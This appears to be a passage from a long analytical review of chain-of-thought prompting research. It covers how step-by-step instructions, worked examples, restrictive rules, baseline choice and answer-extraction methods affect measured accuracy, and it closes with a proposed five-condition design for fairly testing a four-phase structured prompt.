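If a model already reasons without being told to, an instruction to reason should have little effect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton report, using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They compared "Think step by step" with a baseline instruction to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. Eight models answered each question 25 times under each instruction. The table shows the change in average accuracy for six of them.

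| Model | Type | Change with "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | General-purpose | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o mini | General-purpose | +4.4 points (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3 points |

For the general-purpose models, this is the gain from writing out any reasoning at all. The reasoning models probably reasoned under both instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* similarly reports that a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, still thought when told to answer directly if its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks, was at medium or above.

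The step-by-step instruction made the reasoning models take 20–80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds more per request. In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about reasoning and no answer format, and most models still wrote a little reasoning. Someone who normally just asks the question therefore has less to gain from the instruction than the table suggests. Rewording the instruction made almost no difference, but none of the reported conditions used a list of phases.

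The instruction also changed how consistently the models answered correctly. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points, or 34 of the 198 questions. That share fell by 13.1 points, or 26 questions, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model can become less consistent even as its average improves. If it has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the chance that all 25 attempts are correct is

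p²⁵

which is only 47% when p is 0.97. Suppose a model always answers the easy half of a test correctly and is right 20% of the time on the hard half. Its average is 60%, and it gets 50% of the questions right every time. If an instruction raises the hard half to 45% but lowers the easy half to 97%, the average rises to 71%, while the share of questions it always gets right falls to about 23%. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models behaved like this, improving on difficult questions but making occasional errors on easy ones.

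A light instruction can still help models that were trained on mathematics but don't reason at length. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. One was Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model that Mistral built for mathematics. The last two columns of the table show the best result with one to 16 solved examples. The examples in the final column were correct solutions that the model itself had written after "Let's think step by step".

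| Model | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Human-written examples | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

All three models gained from the short instruction, Mathstral and Qwen by 2.3 points each and Llama by 14.1. Llama probably gained more because of how it begins its answers. One problem was to find the total amount of water in a mixture of 9 litres of an orange drink that is two-thirds water and 15 litres of a pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. Given only the problem, Llama opened with "16 liters". It then worked out the correct total, 6 + 9 = 15, but kept going and returned to 16. The experimenters put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's response, so it could no longer begin with a number.

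Pushkin and colleagues expect that free-form reasoning will eventually do better than even this short instruction. Their results don't show that yet, since the instruction helped all three models they tested. Although the paper is from 2026, none of these models is a reasoning model in the sense used here, so applying the trend to reasoning models is a guess.

### When examples and rules get in the way

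Solved examples written by people lowered Mathstral's accuracy by at least 9.6 points. Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show the model how to reason, but they also make it imitate an unfamiliar style and format, and may draw its attention to details of other problems. If the model would have reasoned well without the examples, they only distract it.

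With examples it had written itself, Mathstral came within a point of its score with the short instruction alone. This supports the explanation based on style, since having examples in the prompt can't by itself explain the loss. Imitating human solutions might also have led Mathstral to write out less of its working.

Reasoning models don't all react to examples this way. *Symbolic or Numerical?* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 193 physics problems from SciBench. Adding three worked examples to a step-by-step prompt raised its average accuracy from 75.9% to 81.3%. The same change lowered the accuracy of two smaller models trained on R1's output, from 72.4% to 63.9% and from 62.8% to 59.6%. The general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 fell from 59.5% to 37.1%. Only the strongest of the four models benefited, the opposite of what we would expect if examples distracted stronger models more.

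The paper also reports that R1's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 66.1% in thermodynamics and rose from 62.5% to 84.8% in classical dynamics, but two of these scores may be in the wrong columns. There were 66 thermodynamics problems and 56 in classical dynamics. No whole number of right answers out of 66 gives 66.1%, and none out of 56 gives 84.8%. Swapped, the scores fit exactly, as 37 out of 56 and 56 out of 66. R1 would then have improved in every subject. (The original 76.5% fits neither set, so there may be other errors.)

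A procedure can also do harm by discouraging the model from going back to earlier steps. Suppose a reasoning model starts the sled problem with N = mg, then notices while solving for the force that the rope also lifts the sled. Without a set procedure, it would probably return to the force balance. If the prompt tells it to complete each phase before starting the next, it may continue with the mistake.

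Rules about what knowledge a model may use can also backfire. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K: the problem alone, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a set of restrictive rules. The third prompt called the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid common sense and outside knowledge, and show every calculation. These rules limit which knowledge the model may use but don't impose the four phases.

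| Prompt | GPT-4o mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.36% |
| Rules | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this a "prompting inversion" because the rules beat the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o but lost to it on GPT-5. The evidence for an advantage on GPT-4o is weak, since it solved only four more problems with the rules. An exact paired test counts only the problems that one prompt solved and the other didn't, and assumes that each was equally likely to favour either prompt. If there were only four such problems, all favouring the rules, p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Khan's breakdown of errors suggests that the rules may have fixed six problems and introduced errors in two others, in which case p is about 0.29.

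One of the four problems is also flawed. It gives the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and asks for the next term, stating that each term is the previous one plus its own position. That rule would make the second term 4, not 3. The terms increase by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so 17 is at least as good an answer as the expected 18. GPT-4o answered 17 with the step-by-step prompt, and Khan counted it as wrong.

The evidence for the second half is firmer. On the full set, GPT-5 solved 31 fewer problems with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt. The p-value would be below 0.01 even in the least favourable case, where GPT-5 never failed the same problem under both prompts. But it solved 1,238 problems with the rules, the same number as when it was given the problem alone. The rules also required GPT-5 to work step by step, and they seem to have cancelled the benefit of doing so. The step-by-step prompt raised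 accuracy by 2.4 points over the problem alone, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 does best without instructions.

Khan's examples suggest how the rules could have this effect. In one GSM8K problem, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. The expected answer is two years, but under the rules GPT-5 read the phrase literally, added two years to one and got three. In another problem, a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 treated the phrase as possibly meaning the same total takings and refused to answer. The same literalness helped GPT-4o on a problem that called for 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't come, where the step-by-step prompt led it to subtract the absent guests twice.

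It isn't clear which model produced the GPT-5 results. Khan calls it "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but that date is about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The name may be a mistake, or the model may have been something else. Until someone repeats the test on an identifiable version of GPT-5, the inversion is plausible but not established for that model.

### What developers advise

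OpenAI and Anthropic both advise against prescribing the steps of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, warns that asking for step-by-step thinking may not help and can sometimes hurt. It recommends writing short, direct prompts that are very specific about the goal, and trying them without examples first.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* explains that older prompts often describe the process in too much detail because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, such detail can add noise, narrow the range of approaches the model considers and make its answers mechanical. The guide advises developers to describe the result they want and prescribe steps only where the exact path matters.

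Anthropic suggests that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by hand, because the model's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". But it still recommends two common features of structured prompts, worked examples that each give a problem, a method and an answer, and a final check against stated criteria. It describes the final check as reliable for catching errors in coding and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the advice on checking, because it checks its work well unprompted and may check too much if told to.

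The companies give a few supporting figures, all from coding agents, which are programs that let a model write and test code over many steps. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Much of the deleted text was there to prevent mistakes that newer models rarely make. For example, Anthropic replaced a strict rule against long comments with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

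This shows that the instructions had become unnecessary for those evaluations, but not that they did harm. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, however, reports that in a sample of internal tests, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI describes these figures as directional. The changes included removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of removing a list of phases from a physics prompt.

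Conflicting instructions may account for some of the harm. Anthropic found requests that called for appropriate documentation but also prohibited comments. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to use some of its reasoning to do so. A structured prompt can create a similar conflict if it requires a full list of assumptions when the user wants only a number.

A model that follows instructions more faithfully will more reliably carry out a checking phase, whether that phase is useful or badly designed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at handling long instructions but also more sensitive to their content, so unclear or contradictory guidance may make it stop early.

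### Goals, constraints and ill-defined problems

A strong model can still need more than the bare question. OpenAI advises developers to drop unnecessary steps but to supply background knowledge, firm constraints and criteria for success, which ill-defined problems often lack. Someone who asks for the best way to get a loaded sled across a snowfield may mean the fastest, the safest or the least tiring. The model cannot determine which by reasoning, but the user can specify it in one sentence. That sentence improves the representation of the problem without dictating how to solve it.

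Guidance on procedure may help with such problems too. Li and colleagues found that named phases raised the scores of the strongest models they tested, though mostly on dilemmas. Yang and Wang's instruction to check for missing or impossible data made newer Claude models much better at rejecting flawed problems. These models were stronger than those Li and colleagues tested, but the instruction covered only one phase.

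Anthropic itself recommends a procedure for complex research, which is one kind of ill-defined task. Its guide suggests telling Claude to develop several competing hypotheses, track its confidence in each, and regularly criticise its own plan. The guide gives no measurements, so this advice is based on experience rather than evidence. The steps have no fixed order, and the model revisits its plan as it learns more, which avoids one of the problems with a strict sequence of phases.

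OpenAI's method for shortening prompts would work equally well for testing a structured one. A developer starts with a prompt that works, removes one group of instructions at a time and repeats the same tests. A four-phase prompt would be compared with four shorter versions, each missing one phase, and with the problem alone. When accuracy is already high, such a test requires many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 94% to 95.5%, an experimenter would need about 3,500 independent answers under each prompt, though using the same problems for both prompts could reduce that number.

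## How the baseline and the scoring change the measured gain

Collecting more answers makes a measured gain more precise but doesn't correct a mistaken baseline. Measuring a gain over direct answers means assuming that the model answered directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons with such a baseline. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning first.

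### Two ways to get a direct answer

To measure how much this matters, they collected direct answers in two ways. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. They compared both with "Let's think step by step".

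In one MATH-500 problem, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by instead. When prompted for the answer alone, a Qwen3 model generated 84 tokens, including an explanation that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and gave the correct answer, 3/2. With the answer box already open, it output 10 × 3/2, which is incorrect because it gives the result of the division instead of the multiplier.

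The main panel had 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Small changes in a prompt can change accuracy, so the experimenters ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn templates with different wording and layout, and averaged the results. For a final test, they kept a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

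Many models did not follow the request to leave out their working. Ariel and colleagues found that, despite this request, an average of 43% of a model's answers ran past 16 tokens on each of the two mathematics sets, and 32% did on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A check of a sample of the answers by another model found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones, and in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long answers just added text, such as a restatement of the question.

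Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't ensure a baseline without reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking switched off still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of replies to open-ended questions. Models did this least on yes/no questions, more on multiple-choice questions and most on open-ended ones. Technical problems are usually open-ended, so their direct-answer baselines are especially likely to contain reasoning. Stricter instructions raised the share of replies containing only an answer from almost zero to about 40%, but lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

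### Correcting the gain

The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, its accuracy in the same chain-of-thought condition was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced answers.

A simple model explains most of the difference. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, R accuracy in the requested baseline and F accuracy in the forced baseline. Suppose long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Then

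R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The right-hand side is the corrected gain. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so its corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. That is close to the measured gain of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9).

The table shows the same calculation for all four benchmarks. It uses 100 questions per benchmark, except on MATH-500. HotpotQA answers are often long names, so for that benchmark w counts only answers over 64 tokens.

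| Benchmark | w | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The assumptions hold only roughly. Across the panel, long requested answers on MATH-500 were correct 38.0% of the time. On those questions, the models scored 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting and 17.7% in the forced baseline. The long answers therefore provided about 70% of the benefit of reasoning. Models also reasoned more often on harder questions, but the formula applies one average gain to all questions.

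The correction works best for mathematics. On MATH-500, the forced baseline put 84 of 406 pairs of models in a different order from the requested baseline, and the correction reduced this to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48. It failed on HotpotQA, where the number rose from 84 to 88, because a long answer there is often just a long name. It also failed on BIG-Bench Hard when the scoring accepted only boxed answers, because many short answers got no credit for lack of a box.

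The formula also cannot describe a model that does better when someone else starts its reply. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out any working, but its MATH-500 accuracy was 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Its gain was therefore larger over the requested baseline than over the forced one, whereas multiplying by 1 − w can only make a gain smaller.

### Which models seem to gain most

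Models differ greatly in how often they reason without being asked, so the baseline also affects which ones seem to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, about one pair of models in five changed order (20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Two random templates with the same baseline ranked 92–96% of pairs the same way, so prompt wording in general doesn't explain the changes. Adding six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, left the share at about one in five.

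Some general claims about prompting also depend on the baseline. Larger models gained more on MATH-500 in seven of eight model series when the baseline used requested answers, but in only four when it used forced answers. Showing the models five GSM8K questions with answers but no working lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points in the forced one. In the requested baseline, the examples cut w from 43.7% to 4.0%, removing most of the helpful reasoning that the models had been doing without being asked.

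The wording of the prompt also matters. When it didn't mention working, every GSM8K answer was long, and almost half the pairs changed order between baselines. When it forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% throughout. A baseline prompt containing only the problem, like GPT-4o's on the Olympiad problems, therefore probably elicits free-form reasoning.

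The right baseline depends on how the models will be used. A company that will ask its models for short answers should measure gains against that same request. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that can use chain-of-thought prompting on only a third of its models. If the team chose those models by forced-baseline gains but then used requested answers, it lost 13.1 more points per chosen model on MATH-500 than if it had chosen by requested-baseline gains. A team that doesn't know which kind of answer it will use can limit the loss by splitting its trial questions between the two baselines. The choice of baseline is getting harder to avoid because the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off.

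### Three comparisons for a structured prompt

If S is accuracy with a structured prompt, its gain over a forced direct answer has two parts:

S − F = (S − C) + (C − F)

Only S − C depends on the phases. If the phases added nothing, so that a four-phase prompt worked exactly as well on Qwen4-Max as "Let's think step by step", the prompt would still show a gain on MATH-500 of 16.0 points over forced answers, or 2.7 points over requested ones.

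The gain measures something different with each baseline. Even S − C may not come from the phases, because a structured prompt usually makes the model write more, as the cognitive tools did, and the extra text could help by itself.

| Structured prompt compared with | Possible sources of a gain |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | Written reasoning of any kind, its length, or the phases |
| Free-form reasoning | Length, or the phases |
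| Free-form reasoning of equal length | The phases, or other instructions that come with them |

Ordinary free-form reasoning is the right baseline for someone deciding whether to use the prompt. If the phases help by making the model write out a check it would otherwise skip, the extra length is part of the benefit. Comparing responses of equal length shows whether the phases make better use of the text.

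Giving both prompts the same token limit is not enough to match the length of their replies. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed, so the limit was a poor guide to how much they wrote. A tight limit can cut replies off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that with a 256-token limit on GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 87.5% without its thinking mode and 18.0% with it. The limit cut off 98.6% of the replies with thinking. At 2,048 tokens, the two modes did equally well.

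A required procedure can score below the baseline in the same way. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) compared a single call to GPT-5.4 mini with a system that also planned, checked and repaired its answers to financial questions. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call got 18% right and the system almost none, because planning left no room for an answer. The system overtook the single call somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, so an experiment with only one limit could have favored either.

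### Where written reasoning helps

Structured prompts are mostly written for the subjects where comparing them with direct answers is most misleading. *To CoT or not to CoT?* collects 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words by a fixed procedure), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

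The paper's own experiments, with 14 models and 20 sets of problems, had similar results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. That partly reflects how the model wrote its reply, but it fits the idea that written reasoning mainly helps with calculation. The experimenters also checked that direct answers appeared early in the replies, which makes it less likely that the models wrote out reasoning first. Ariel and colleagues tested the claim again on BIG-Bench Hard. Symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when the baseline was requested direct answers and 18.2 points more when it was forced ones, so the conclusion holds with both.

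Another experiment in *To CoT or not to CoT?* is more directly relevant to the phases. Models wrote a formal plan for a mathematics or logic problem, then answered straight from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a program. In many cases, having a plan accounted for little of the gain over direct answers. Working through the plan helped much more, and using the program was usually most accurate.

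### Finding the answer in the reply

A scoring program has to find an answer before it can mark it. Ariel and colleagues scored replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only if it was in the required box, while content scoring also accepted one written elsewhere. Human raters checked a sample of the GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard answers that only content scoring had accepted, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

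Requiring answers in a box can inflate the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting by about 40 points. When asked for short answers on HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually left out the box that strict scoring requires. Strict scoring put its short-answer accuracy at 18.8% and its gain at 42.8 points. Content scoring put them at 61.3% and 2.9 points.

Solved examples can also make better formatting look like better problem-solving. In the requested baseline on BIG-Bench Hard, adding five solved questions raised accuracy by 21.7 points with strict scoring but only 1.4 with content scoring. The strict-scoring gain was larger mostly because the models learned from the examples to use the box. The eight-step prompt that Ebouky and colleagues tested may also have scored higher because of its answer format.

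Reasoning models are particularly hard to score because their replies may mention several candidate answers. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five extraction rules to models' answers on MMLU. Qwen3-8B scored higher than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions under a rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is X", but lower than both under a more flexible version of that rule. When the researchers instead gave each model its own reasoning back and had it continue from "Answer:", scores were 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than under the best rule for each model, and the largest Qwen3 model came first.

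The failure rate also varies across models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model on one set of science questions, but in none from the 9-billion-parameter version. Evaluators can reduce such errors. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the mathematics platform MathArena asked models to restate answers that its program couldn't read, had another model mark the answers as well, and reviewed every disagreement by hand, which was necessary for fewer than 1% of answers.

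### Better explanations without better answers

Even when answers are extracted perfectly, researchers must still decide what the score should reward. In *Prompt the problem*, Schorcht, Buchholtz and Baumanns (2024) used three classic problems, including how to measure exactly six quarts of water with a four-quart and a nine-quart pail. They tried four prompts: the problem alone, a request to go step by step, an invitation to ask questions first, and a solved example. They ran each prompt 30 times per problem on each of three versions of GPT, producing 1,080 outputs. Trained student raters judged whether each solution was specific, clear and correct, and whether it described a strategy, changed the representation (from words to an equation, for instance) and looked back at the result.

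The prompts had no significant effect on correctness or clarity, and nearly all solutions were specific enough. Schorcht and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step prompt and the invitation to ask questions improved the quality of the process. However, only the strategy criterion supports this conclusion, and after correction for multiple comparisons, each of the two prompts significantly outperformed only the solved example. The example may simply have made the explanations worse, since it didn't always closely match the problem. The one given for a problem about apples, for instance, had a different structure.

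The evidence that correctness was unaffected is also weak. Going step by step multiplied the odds of a correct solution by an estimated 0.78 compared with inviting questions, but the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 13.4, which allows for a large effect in either direction. The study does show that a prompt can affect explanations and answers differently, which matters for mark schemes that reward explanations, as the Olympiad's did.

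A model used as a judge can give an answer credit for its labels alone. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026), one such judge gave 10 out of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the labels of a scientific procedure.

### The design of a fair test

İşcan tested a prompt that tells a model to treat its code as a hypothesis and subject it to severe tests, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper. One control kept the headings of the procedure but removed the instructions under them, and another replaced the procedure with general programming advice of the same length. These controls suit a structured prompt equally well. Unit tests, which run the code and check its output, determined whether it was correct. For the small model, a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed.

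| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full procedure | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| General advice of equal length | 54.3% | 96.9% |

On the small model, the full procedure did much better than the task alone, but the headings alone did just as well as the full procedure, and the general advice was only 2.4 points behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had too little room to improve for the test to show much. The small model's result may not carry over to single attempts, since a prompt can improve the score over eight attempts just by making them more varied.

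Placebo prompts can show that a gain has a different cause than the obvious one. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding French–English vocabulary to the prompt raised a small French model's scores on English tasks by 2.33 points, but a placebo of unrelated text raised them by 2.60. An earlier estimate of 5 to 9 points also included the effect of a change in the answer template. Structure can still matter in other settings. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) reports that training on structured reasoning raised scores by 3.66%, compared with 1.69% when meaningless tokens of the same length replaced the summaries in the training text.

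A fair test of the four phases could use five conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | The problem and the opening of the answer box |
| Free-form reasoning | The problem and a request for a detailed solution |
| Equal-length reasoning | The same request, general advice as long as the phase instructions, and an instruction to keep working |
| Headings only | The request and the names of the four phases |
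| Four phases | The request, the names and the instructions for each phase |

In the equal-length condition, the model should keep writing until its solution is about as long as the one it wrote for the same problem with the four phases, so that the solutions match in length as well as the prompts. The general advice must also leave the problem intact. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) had to repair a placebo whose pilot version had damaged the task, and then replaced only one block of the prompt and kept the layout.

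Everything else, from the model version to the answer format, must be the same in all five conditions. The token limit should be high enough that it rarely cuts off a solution, and the experimenter should report how many tokens the model used. Testing several wordings of each prompt would show whether a result depends on one particular wording. The problems should be new to the model and hard enough that free-form reasoning fails on a fair number of them.

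Graders should see only the final answer, not the prompt or the reasoning. A separate score can measure explanation quality. The experimenter should also report how many replies in each condition had no readable answer or hit the length limit, and count how often free-form solutions already contain each phase of the structured prompt.

Before collecting any data, the experimenter should name the main comparisons, which are the four phases against free-form reasoning and against equal-length reasoning. Using the same problems in every condition greatly reduces the number needed. If the phases correct the answers to 8% of the problems and spoil the answers to 5%, for a gain of three points, about 1,130 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain in a single comparison. With different problems for each prompt, and accuracy rising from 70% to 73%, the same chance would require about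 3,550 problems per prompt.
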